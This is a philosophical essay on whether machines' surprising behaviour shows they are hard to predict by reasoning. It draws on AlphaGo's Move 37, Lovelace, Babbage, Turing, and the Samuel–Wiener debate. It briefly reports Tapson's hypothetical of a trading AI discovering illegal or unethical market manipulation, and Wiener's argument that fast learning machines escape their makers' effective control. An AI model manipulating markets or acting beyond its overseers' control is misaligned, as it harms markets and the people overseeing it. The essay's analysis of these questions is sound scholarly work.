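# Whether surprising machine behaviour shows that machines are hard to predict from human-legible reasoning

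## The inference from surprise to unpredictability

Computers have surprised their builders and users since the first machines ran. A program finds a move that no expert expected, or earns a high score in a way its designers had not thought of. Such stories spread widely, and people who retell them often conclude that if even the builders did not predict the behaviour, nobody can work out in advance what a machine will do.

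That lesson is an inference from the fact that machines have surprised people to the claim that human-legible reasoning predicts machines badly. Human-legible reasoning means using what is known about a machine, its goal and its setting to draw conclusions about its behaviour, in steps a person can follow and check, without running the machine. For example, if a chess program checks every legal move and always plays checkmate when it finds one, anyone who knows this and sees a mate in one on the board can predict that the program will give mate, and can show a sceptic why. If the inference is sound, reasoning like this rarely predicts much about any machine complicated enough to matter.

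### A commentary on AlphaGo

A well-known public example involves AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Later that month Tapson (2016), in *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable*, drew a lesson about AI in general from the win.

Tapson grants that rules written by programmers give "reasonably predictable results". But he argues that when a program learns by trial and error, playing itself millions of times and exploring strategies no human would try, "we have no insight into the methods it will derive". His evidence is Move 37 of the second Go game, a move that startled professional players. He says a stock-trading program would likewise rediscover every known way of raising returns and find several unknown ones, some of them illegal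 or unethical, and that nobody can forbid a method nobody has thought of. He concludes that it is "farcical to think that we will be able to predict" the worst-case behaviour of AI systems when we cannot even imagine their probable behaviour.

Others have drawn the same conclusion from Move 37. In a 2019 book excerpted by Founding Fuel, Hosanagar describes the move as something AlphaGo's own developers could not understand, and adds that designers often cannot tell why such systems behave as they do.

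Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a scholarly version of the inference, with a proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. Yampolskiy adds that the problem already exists in narrower systems, since the developers of the chess program Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did not know what their programs would decide at each turn. Even if the proof is sound, it covers only systems smarter than any person, and only precise predictions of their decisions. The popular inference extends to ordinary machines and to behaviour in general, and it is based on individual surprising episodes.

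### The kinds of machine involved

Tapson's contrast between programmed rules and learning matters because machines differ in how much of their behaviour anyone wrote down. Programmers specify each step that payroll software carries out. A search program also runs on hand-written rules, but the rules describe how to look for an answer. In a chess program of this kind, programmers write the procedure for choosing moves but not the moves themselves. The program generates sequences of possible moves and replies, scores the final positions with a formula, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

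A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions. Training adjusts these numbers little by little to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Designers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they don't set each number themselves. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worries Tapson, works by trial and error, making actions that led to a higher numerical score more likely. Designers write the scoring rule, and the strategy develops during training. A language model is a neural network for text. Given some words, it can return a probability for each possible next word, and repeatedly drawing from those probabilities produces sentences.

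AlphaGo mixed several of these. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) explained two months before the match that searching all possible sequences of moves has no chance in Go, because the space of sequences is more than a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) times larger than in chess. The designers combined search with two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, one network selects the next move and the other predicts the winner. The networks learned first from thousands of expert games and then, through reinforcement learning, by playing other versions of the program. Hosanagar's picture of developers who supplied past games and stood back omits much of what they designed.

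### The premises

Tapson does not set his argument out step by step. Written in full, the inference needs something like this:

1. The machine's behaviour surprised competent people who knew the system.
2. Those people had reasoned as well as the available knowledge allowed.
3. Such cases are typical of machines.
4. Therefore human-legible reasoning predicts machines badly.

Each premise rules out a simpler explanation of the surprise. If the surprised people did not know the system, they may only have lacked information that others had. If they knew it but never thought the matter through, their surprise is little evidence of what careful thought could have achieved. And if people retell the case because it is rare, it does not show how often reasoning succeeds. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see many unlikely events happen, since events given a 10% chance will happen one time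 in ten.

The premise about good reasoning is probably the hardest to check. Few people write down what they expect of a machine before they switch it on, and hindsight bias makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was. So the claim that people should have foreseen the outcome needs evidence just as much as the claim that nobody could have.

### Surprise as a fact about a person, and as a number

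*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and stresses that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes surprise from novelty, which means never having come up before. A familiar event can surprise someone who did not expect it just then. In terms of probability, a surprise is an outcome that a particular person thought unlikely or had not considered at all.

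Where the person did give a probability, surprise has a size. Anikin (2026), in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, gives the standard formula: the surprisal of an event with predicted probability p is −log₂ p, in units called bits. A certain event carries 0 bits and a fair coin toss carries 1. For an outcome with 1 chance in 10,000 the sum is

−log₂(1/10,000) = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits,

a little more than the surprisal of thirteen heads in a row. Someone who had given the same outcome 1 chance in 4 would record 2 bits. Nothing about the event differs between the two cases; the predictors do.

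Google DeepMind gives this same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Move 37. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, explains in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit that it was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a player would select the move. The 13.3 bits therefore measure how surprising the move was under a forecast about human players. A forecast of AlphaGo's play might have given a quite different number.

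Surprisal is a limited measure of surprise. It can't be calculated for an outcome nobody thought of, because nobody stated a probability for it, and many of the best stories involve such outcomes. A high surprisal also doesn't always go with astonishment. In a lottery with 10,000 equally likely tickets, every possible draw has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, but the result astonishes nobody. Another measure, Bayesian surprise, captures part of what the lottery lacks. Anikin describes it as the difference between a person's beliefs before and after the event. A lottery draw doesn't change beliefs about the lottery, while a strange winning move may change a spectator's whole idea of what a program can do. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) classifies eighteen measures of surprise.

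### Predictable by whom, and at what level

If surprise depends on the person, so does predictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a definition. Fix a family of predictors with a limited budget b of data, memory, computing time and the like. The unpredictability Q of some outcome v is then

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)],

where p̂ is a predictor's probability forecast, S is a penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome, E is the average over cases, and the minimum runs over all predictors within the budget. In words, it is the average penalty that the best affordable predictor still pays. A bigger budget can lower it, and so can a better idea.

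In an experiment reported in the same paper, Burnell and colleagues tried to predict whether software agents in a competition would succeed at particular navigation tasks. They compared several methods on the same agents and tasks using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Always predicting the most common outcome scored 0.453. Using the overall success rate scored 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A statistical model given the agent and all the recorded features of the task scored 0.148. A model given only the agent and three features (the reward's size, distance and position) did almost as well, at 0.154.

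Some uncertainty may remain however much information a predictor has. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even a perfectly informed predictor will average a Brier score of 0.21. Uncertainty also depends on when the forecast is made, because a forecast about a machine that nobody has built yet rests on less evidence than one made after months of testing.

Then there is the question of what exactly the predictor is trying to foresee. Three levels are worth keeping apart:

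- The exact output is the finest: this move, this sentence, this action.
- The kind of behaviour is coarser, for example that a system will collect points instead of finishing a race.
- The result is the coarsest, for example that the program will win.

An observer may be able to predict a machine's behaviour at one level of detail but not at another. Yampolskiy concedes that the developers of Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero could not predict the program's individual decisions but could predict that it would try to win. Coarser predictions are usually easier, but not always. In a forced exchange of pieces, a chess player may know the program's next move for certain and have no idea who will win the game.

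Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that prediction comes in degrees. Even the best scientific predictions are not perfectly precise or certain, so a proof that nobody can predict a system perfectly does not show that the system is unpredictable in the ordinary sense. How accurate a prediction needs to be depends partly on what the predictor wants to know.

In his trading example, Tapson says that nobody can foresee the methods the program would find, and that may well be true of its exact trades. But he also forecasts a kind of behaviour, using reasoning a reader can follow at every step. He argues from the program's goal and the nature of markets that it would manipulate prices, and he names two forms of manipulation.

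### Reasoning, running and extrapolating

The conclusion of the inference concerns only one way of predicting. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes how someone might reason about a chess computer. From what he calls the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and works out its response. From the intentional stance, one asks which move would be most rational given the goal of the game, its rules and the information the machine has, and expects that move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design, yet an opponent could still get somewhere by asking what the best move was. He called such predictions "very precarious", since they fail when the design is flawed or when the predictor is simply worse at finding good moves than the machine. (He also describes a physical stance, which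 traces the electrical events inside the computer. It would work in principle, and nobody would bother.)

A second way to predict a machine is to run it, or a copy of it, and watch. For some systems there may be no other way to get the full answer. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines a class of large-scale behaviours that follow from a system's rules and starting conditions but that one can derive "only by simulation", that is, by working through the system's steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi contrasts a pendulum, whose position at any moment can be calculated from a formula, with a pinball machine, which has no simple formula, so one has to play or simulate the round. The line between simulation and reasoning is not sharp, because following a program's instructions by hand for five steps is a way of reasoning about it, but doing so for five million steps is in effect running it.

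People can also extend a statistical trend without knowing why it holds. A scaling law, for instance, is a fitted curve that relates a model's average prediction error to its size and the computing power and data used to train it. Developers use this curve to predict how well a model will do before they train it. Trends can also help predict single cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes work by Zhou and colleagues, who trained a small statistical model to predict which data-formatting tasks the language model GPT-3 would get wrong. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

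When human-legible reasoning fails to predict a machine's behaviour, people might still be able to predict it from tests or past trends. Someone can also foresee, through such reasoning, a kind of failure that a short test never triggers.

### Who was surprised

Whether the premise about competence holds depends on who was surprised. A designer knows the system's goal, training and test results. A domain expert knows the task, such as Go or stock trading, but may know little about the machine. An onlooker has no special knowledge of either and usually hears about the episode from the news, so their surprise mostly reflects what the news had led them to expect.

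Lee Sedol, an expert Go player, was surprised by the result of his first game against AlphaGo. "I never thought I would lose," he told reporters afterward, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible. But AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Anyone who knew of that match, as the designers certainly did, had evidence that earlier forecasters lacked.

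A designer who plays Go badly will fail to foresee most of their program's good moves, but may still have sound reasons to expect it to win. Hosanagar's complaint that the developers could not understand Move 37 concerns explaining a move after the event, not predicting it, and a person who cannot explain one move can still predict a good deal else. Tapson supports his claim about the move with a commentator's remark that it was "not a human move" and with the fifteen minutes that Lee spent out of the room afterwards. Both are reactions to the move as a piece of Go play, and Tapson reports nothing about what AlphaGo's designers had expected.

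## Turing's remarks on surprise and the objection they answered

The question of whether a machine can surprise anyone is older than electronic computers and grew out of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose calculator that was to run on punched cards. The English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing it in the 1830s and never finished it. He lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French two years later. Ada Lovelace translated it into English in 1843. According to an editor's note to the sketch by Menabrea and Lovelace, she added her own Notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage.

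### Lovelace's claim about origin

Lovelace opens the last of these, Note G, by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She writes, in the Classics in the History of Psychology reprint, that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a piece of mathematics, but it has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

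This is a claim about where results come from. Lovelace didn't think that knowing what you ordered the engine to do meant knowing what result you would get. In Note F she points out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has yet worked out, so long as somebody knows the series of operations. Her example is the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 coefficients. Fourteen of these differed even in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She says the engine would entirely remove such errors of calculation. To do so, it would have to produce numbers that nobody reliably had.

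Note G then sets out a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, which appear in many mathematical formulas. The procedure needs only twenty-five operation cards, however many of the numbers the engine calculates. Someone who has the cards knows every operation but still has to carry them out to learn the fiftieth number. Lovelace also allows that people might invent arbitrary rules, run the engine on them, and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement.

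### Babbage's number sequence

Babbage had already described an engine whose output would astonish most people watching it. The description comes from *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), his book on science and religion, where he argues that an apparent break in the laws of nature may follow from a wider law that held from the start. In the passage that The Victorian Web quotes, he asks the reader to sit before the engine and watch numbers appear on a wheel: 1, 2, 3 and so on, each larger by one than the last. The run continues without exception up to 100,000,001. The next number is 100,010,002, which is 10,000 too large, and the number after that is 30,000 too large. In modern notation, the nth number is

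n, as long as n ≤ 100,000,001, and after that n + 10,000 × k(k + 1)/2, where k = n − 100,000,001.

The new rule lasts for 2,761 terms. Another replaces it for about 1,430 terms, then another for about 950, and so on.

The audience is imagined, because the regular run alone would take more than three years at one number a second. Babbage did have part of a real machine to work from. In a note on the engine's history, also on The Victorian Web, he says he based the book's first illustration on calculations made by a small portion of his earlier engine, which was working in 1833.

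Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of extrapolation, can estimate how surprised the spectator should be. It gives a pattern that has held n times in a row a 1/(n + 2) chance of breaking on the next trial. For Babbage's spectator, that chance is about 1 in 100 million, a surprisal of 26.6 bits, which is twice the figure for Move 37. The surprisal is zero for the person who set the wheels. Babbage insists that the jump followed from the original setting as necessarily as any other number did, and that someone could have known it in advance just as fully.

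He foresaw the first jump exactly, but he knew only that further changes of rule would follow. He admits that he could not use the mathematics of his day to calculate when the more distant ones would come, so he would have had to run the machine to find out. In a later chapter, available on The Victorian Web, he also says that his mechanism contained "much more than I had leisure to study".

In his 1864 memoir, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*, Babbage imagines an engine with a lever that can be moved only at moments known to its maker. When someone moves it, the engine breaks the rule it has been following. If the maker shares the secret with a user, the user can announce the exception beforehand and look like a prophet, or keep quiet until it happens and seem to work a miracle, even though the machine does the same thing in both cases and only the audience's knowledge differs.

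### Turing's reply

A century after Lovelace, Alan Turing, a British mathematician who had designed one of the first electronic computers, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then considers nine objections, the sixth of which is Lovelace's.

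The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote in 1949 that Lovelace's words did not rule out a future machine that learns. Turing agrees, saying that her evidence gave her no reason to believe in such a machine but did not show that there could be none. He adds that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could be programmed to imitate any machine that moves through a series of distinct states. So if any such machine can originate something, an Analytical Engine with enough storage and speed can too. Turing thinks this argument probably never occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

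Turing then rewords the objection to say that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replies that people can't be certain their own original work didn't simply grow from what they were taught or from well-known general principles. He thinks it better to say that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he can answer that claim directly: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

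Turing immediately attributes his surprise to the way he calculates. He doesn't calculate enough to decide what to expect, or he calculates in a "hurried, slipshod fashion" and takes risks. He might assume, for instance, that the voltage at one point is the same as at another. By the time he has done the experiment he has forgotten the assumption, and the result surprises him. Quoted without this explanation, the sentence sounds like evidence that machines are hard to predict.

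Turing's surprises would show that machines are hard to predict only if he knew the system and reasoned as well as that knowledge allowed. He knew computers about as well as anyone alive in 1950, but he says he had not reasoned that carefully. A more patient colleague with the same information might well have got the voltage right.

Turing expects a critic to reply that his surprises come from some creative act in his own mind and reflect no credit on the machine. He answers that being surprised takes as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book. He attributes the view that machines cannot surprise people to an assumption philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, that when a mind learns a fact, all the consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it". The assumption is useful in many circumstances, but it is false. Lovelace's cards for the Bernoulli numbers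 are a good counterexample, since they determine the fiftieth number long before anybody knows it.

So a person can know all the rules and still be surprised. In the case of the voltage, a few minutes with a pencil would probably have prevented the surprise. For other programs, it may take more work than anyone could do, and Turing's paper also mentions formal results about questions on machine behaviour that a given machine must fail to answer. His remarks on surprise explain why surprise alone is poor evidence that a program is that hard to predict, but they do not settle how common such programs are.

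In the paper's sample of the game, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't point out the error, and readers can easily miss it even though they have everything they need to notice it.

The same example shows that the level of prediction matters. Someone who took the witness for a machine, and reasoned that computers add correctly, would wrongly predict a correct sum. Turing reasons from the machine's goal, saying that a machine programmed to pass for a person would make mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away. From this we can predict that some sums will be wrong, but not which digit will be off.

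### Predicting with the program and without it

Two other parts of the paper deal with prediction more directly than the remarks on surprise do. In one, Turing is optimistic. He describes a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. A small table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. The table shows that, with the lever off, the lamp will light every three seconds. Turing says that, given the table for any machine of this type, "it is possible to predict what it will do".

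He compares this to the idea, associated with Laplace, that complete knowledge of the universe at one moment would reveal its whole future, and he considers his own version closer to being practical. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In a machine with distinct states, such tiny disturbances don't build up. (A small mistake about the state itself is another matter. One wrong digit in a computer's store can change everything that follows.)

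The wheel has three states, while the Manchester computer of 1950 had about 2^165,000, a number with roughly 50,000 digits. Nobody can survey a table of that size. Turing proposes that a second computer do the predicting, provided it is fast enough, which amounts to running a copy of the machine. His optimism is therefore about prediction by simulation, and is little evidence of how far a person could get by reasoning.

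The other passage is a challenge. Turing is answering people who argue that no set of rules could cover everything a person does, so people cannot be machines. He replies that failing to find such laws doesn't show that there are none, and offers an example:

- He has put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage (a unit is one binary digit).
- Anyone may give it a sixteen-figure number, and it replies with another number within two seconds.
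- He defies anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they have not yet tried.

Some arithmetic shows why Turing was so confident. There are about 10^16 possible inputs, and trying them all at two seconds each would take over 600 million years. In the thousand years he mentions as a reasonable time, an observer could try about 16 billion, or fewer than two in every million. Reasoning backwards from the replies to the program wouldn't help much either. A thousand binary digits can be set in about 10^301 ways. One sixteen-figure reply carries at most 53 bits, so in principle twenty or so replies might be enough to single out the right setting. But the observer would have to find it among 10^301 candidates, which no feasible amount of computing could do without some shortcut.

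The observer's difficulty is real and not due to carelessness, but it applies to an observer who has only the replies. Turing had the program, so he could work out any reply by following the instructions or running them. He had also predicted that the replies would look patternless, which his challenger could not disprove. Modern ciphers depend on the same arrangement, in which the designer deliberately makes the output unpredictable to outsiders and can explain why it is.

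Babbage's spectator and Turing's challenger both see a machine's output but not its design. The spectator infers the wrong rule from a perfect pattern, while the challenger sees no pattern and can infer nothing. Turing notes elsewhere in the paper that watching a machine doesn't normally reveal whether it contains a random element, since a program could get a similar effect by using the digits of π.

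If a machine contains real chance, even its complete design is not enough to predict its exact output. Turing recognised this in a letter to B. Worsley of about June 1951, which *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) reproduces. He writes that a large enough computer could calculate the behaviour of a mechanism built from neurons, so long as the description of a neuron involves only random processes, but then corrects himself to say that one could calculate "random samples of its behaviour".

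Turing's 1950 paper gives the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that has continuously varying parts and gives slightly inexact answers. He says a digital computer couldn't predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π, but it could imitate the answers by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

Those numbers would work equally well as a forecast. An answer of 3.14 would have a surprisal of 0.9 bits, and an answer of 3.12 would have 4.3 bits. If the probabilities matched how often the analyser gave each answer, the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated but still wouldn't know which answer would come next.

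### The teacher of a learning machine

Toward the end of the paper, Turing takes a different approach to Lovelace's objection. He estimates that writing a program for an adult mind by hand would take sixty people about fifty years, so he suggests writing a simpler "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. This was an early proposal for reinforcement learning. Turing had tried educating one small child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

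Turing writes that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet "may still be able to some extent to predict his pupil's behavior". He expects this to apply most strongly to the later education of a machine that grew from a well-tried design. He contrasts it with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment and manages it only with a struggle. He says the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do looks strange in light of this.

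Turing doesn't say how the teacher makes these predictions. The teacher might use human-legible reasoning, working from what the training favoured to what the pupil will do. For example, a schoolteacher who has spent a week rewarding one method of long division can expect a pupil to use that method on the next problem. But the teacher might also extrapolate, noticing that the pupil got nine of the last ten problems right and expecting the same again. The passage fits either account. Turing also gives no figure for "to some extent", and he says that learned processes never produce complete certainty of result.

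Even so, the passage undermines Tapson's inference that people with no insight into a learning program's methods cannot foresee its behaviour. Turing accepts that the teacher is largely ignorant of those methods, but still expects the teacher to predict some of the program's behaviour. Whether teachers of real learning machines can do this is a factual question, and in 1950 there were hardly any such machines to test it on.

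### The 1951 broadcasts

In May and June 1951 the BBC broadcast talks by five British computer pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that the first three speakers each gave a different verdict on Lovelace's remark. Hartree, who opened the series, thought it still applied. He said that a program might alter its own instructions as it ran, but somebody had to think out all those alterations beforehand, and the machine carried them out "literally and blindly".

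The mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if a computer needed 100,000 written instructions to do 100,000 operations, whoever prepared the tape might as well do the sums with pencil and paper. Real machines were powerful because they did "a big job from a few instructions", mainly by jumping back and repeating them, and Newman traced their complicated behaviour to this. This shows how Hartree can be right about programming while programmers are often surprised. Someone who writes a loop of twenty instructions has thought about each instruction, but not about each of the hundred thousand steps that follow.

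In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. He wrote that if a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than claim that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality entirely ours. Sylvie Delacroix, a philosopher of law and technology, quotes this sentence in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021).

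Turing is proposing when to give a machine credit, and his test of foresight is only whether the programmers had anticipated the result. The machine would still get credit if a more careful programmer would have anticipated it. So the broadcast is no better evidence than the 1950 paper for the view that careful reasoning fails to predict machine behaviour.

### Trivial surprises and surprises that change a view

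Delacroix thinks Turing answered the wrong question. Lovelace never mentions surprise, and originating something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising anyone. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise anyone who knows the friend. In an earlier paper, *Taking Turing by surprise?* (2018), she called his reply "a bit quick", partly because the word "surprise" is ambiguous.

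Her 2021 paper distinguishes trivial from non-trivial surprises. Trivial surprises, such as those caused by Turing's wrong voltages, come from our limited ability to store and process data. She remarks that mechanical devices have exposed mistakes in people's calculations since antiquity, and that nobody took this as a sign of thought. Non-trivial surprises lead people to question their understanding of themselves or of the world. She then asks whether an effort at originality helped to produce the surprise or whether it came entirely from the interpretation of the person surprised. In her view, a surprise bears on whether machines think only if it changes someone's understanding and comes partly from such an effort.

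She applies this to Move 37, which made Go experts reconsider their strategic assumptions. Their surprise was not trivial. But she argues that AlphaGo made no attempt to challenge a shared understanding of the game, and that the originality came from the experts when they saw what the move implied. This is close to what Turing expected his critic to say, that the creative act takes place in the person who is surprised.

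In Turing's defence, he offers surprise only as a variant of Lovelace's objection, chosen because he could answer it from experience, and he returns to her original wording when he discusses learning machines. Delacroix acknowledges this later discussion and thinks it had more promise. Her criticism seems right as a reading of Lovelace, but it helps Turing's opponents less than it might appear to, since a machine could fail to originate anything in this demanding sense and still do many things that nobody foresaw.

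A non-trivial surprise is, to some extent, better evidence about predictability than a trivial one. More care would have prevented a surprise caused by a slip in arithmetic, but careful reasoning within a way of thinking about Go would probably have failed to predict a move that overturned it. This partly supplies the premise missing from Turing's testimony, at least for that move and those experts.

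But Babbage's sequence shows that an event can force a drastic change of view and still be easy to predict. The jump after 100,000,001 makes the spectator give up a law that a hundred million observations had confirmed, yet anyone who knows how Babbage set the wheels can easily foresee it. Delacroix herself says that an event can be surprising in the non-trivial sense whether or not anybody anticipated it.

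### Unforeseen, or unexplained

Darren Abramson's 2008 paper on Turing's responses to two objections, which Delacroix quotes, sets a stricter condition than Turing's. To meet what Abramson calls the epistemic-limitation condition, a machine must perform in ways that its creator did not foresee, "or someone with access to the resources its creator did". The condition thus depends on what an equally well-equipped person could have expected, not just on what the creator happened to expect. Turing's voltages fail it, because a careful colleague would have foreseen them. On this reading, his reply to Lovelace about hurried calculations shows only that machines surprise people. His reply about a learning machine is stronger, because a machine whose teacher is ignorant of its workings might meet the condition.

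Delacroix objects that this condition is still a poor account of originality. An attentive mother may be unable to anticipate her toddler's everyday behaviour, but nobody calls the toddler original for that reason. The objection doesn't affect the condition's use as a test of predictability, where it works much better than bare surprise, but the result depends on what counts as a resource. If the creator has a copy of the machine and time to run it, hardly any program without a random element will meet the condition, because the creator can watch the copy first. If the creator may not run the machine, a long multiplication may meet it. Anyone who claims that a machine was unforeseeable to its makers therefore has to specify whether they could run it first, which a claim about human-legible reasoning already rules out.

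In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test, which relies even less on surprise. It depends on whether a machine's designers can *explain* how it produced an output. If they can, they have no reason to credit the machine with creating anything, however much the output startled them. The test easily rules out cases like Turing's, since he could explain a surprising result as soon as he found his mistaken assumption. Delacroix is unconvinced, and groups the test with Abramson's condition as depending only on what people downstream of the machine know.

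Whether a program passes the test depends largely on what counts as an explanation. For any digital computer, a patient designer with a full record can list the steps that led from input to output. If such a list is enough, no program could ever pass. If the explanation must be short enough for a person to grasp, a large neural network might pass with an unremarkable answer, because its designers can trace every multiplication and still be unable to say briefly why it gave that answer and not another.

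A person can also be able to explain a machine's behaviour without being able to predict it, or vice versa. Babbage could explain why his engine would keep changing its rule, but could not predict when the distant changes would come. Turing's teacher knows little about what goes on inside the pupil but still has a fair idea of what it will do. An output could therefore pass the Lovelace Test even though its designers had fully expected it.

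## Knowing every rule without foreseeing the result

Turing guessed that the teacher of a learning machine could partly predict its behaviour, but he had almost no such machines on which to test this. By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel had written a good one, a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) well enough to beat him. In 1960, Samuel and the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew opposite lessons from such machines in the journal *Science*.

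### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, describes the program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). It chooses its moves by the kind of search described earlier for chess, normally looking at least three moves ahead. It looks further along lines where a capture is pending, and always stops at twenty. It then scores the positions it has reached:

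score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as mobility, and the weight w sets how much that feature counts. Finally, the program works back to the present position, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. If move A allows replies leading to scores of +15 and −20, and move B allows replies leading to +3 and +7, the program plays B because it guarantees at least +3.

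Samuel let the program set most of the weights. Two copies of it, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Each time Alpha moves, the program compares the score it gave the position one move earlier with the score it now gets by looking ahead. If the new score is higher, the old one was probably too low, so the program gives more weight to the features that counted in Alpha's favour and less to those that counted against it. Beta keeps the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha wins, Beta takes over Alpha's weights. After three failures, the program sets Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha's scoring has gone wrong. The program also picks its sixteen features from a list of thirty-eight and drops the least useful ones during play.

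Samuel reports that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who programmed it. But in a 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he still describes the program as unable to outplay checkers masters.

He could predict some of its behaviour from the design. He fixed the sign of the piece advantage, and he points out that reversing it would make the program play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces. Learning would then only make it better at giving pieces away. He also knew that it would trade three men for two kings if the trade improved its position, because he had set the value of a king relative to a man at three to two.

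In Samuel's first series of 28 games, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now treated a former advantage as a drawback, or the reverse. Samuel called the learning "quite erratic" and changed the procedure before the next series.

Several of Samuel's early attempts at getting a checkers program to learn failed for a reason that was easy to understand once somebody had thought about it. A simpler version of the program stored positions along with their scores. Two kings against one is a win from almost any position, so if the program had stored all these positions, every move it considered would lead to a winning score, and the scores would give it no basis for choosing the moves that finish the game. Samuel had not properly allowed for this, and he fixed it by reducing a score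 slightly for each move of delay.

### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejects the popular view that a machine can produce only what people put into it and therefore stays under its maker's control. He concedes that people may be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later". But he argues that if a machine acts faster than its makers can work out what it is doing, their criticism may arrive long after it could have made a difference, much as a driver may see a wall too late to brake.

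His main example is checkers. He writes that programs that learn can beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours, with tactics that "may be quite unforeseen", and concludes that they escape their makers' "completely effective control". He also imagines a case where speed isn't the problem, in which the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

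Samuel's own figures show how large the gap in speed was. His machine took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position on sixteen features and usually had about thirty seconds for a move, which leaves time for at most 4,000 positions. Someone who scored one position a minute by hand would need almost three days without a break to predict one move this way, and about three months to predict one side of an average game. (Guessing the best move is quicker, but a weaker player will often guess wrong.)

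Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

Both men can be right. Samuel's claim is about where behaviour comes from, and every weight that Alpha ends up with follows from the instructions, the starting weights and the games played. But a program can still run too fast for anyone, including its author, to work out those consequences in time to act on them, which is Wiener's point.

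Samuel even supplied evidence for the point about time. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel's program by then beat him consistently, and that he credited its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it carry out in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. Wiener had said something similar four years earlier.

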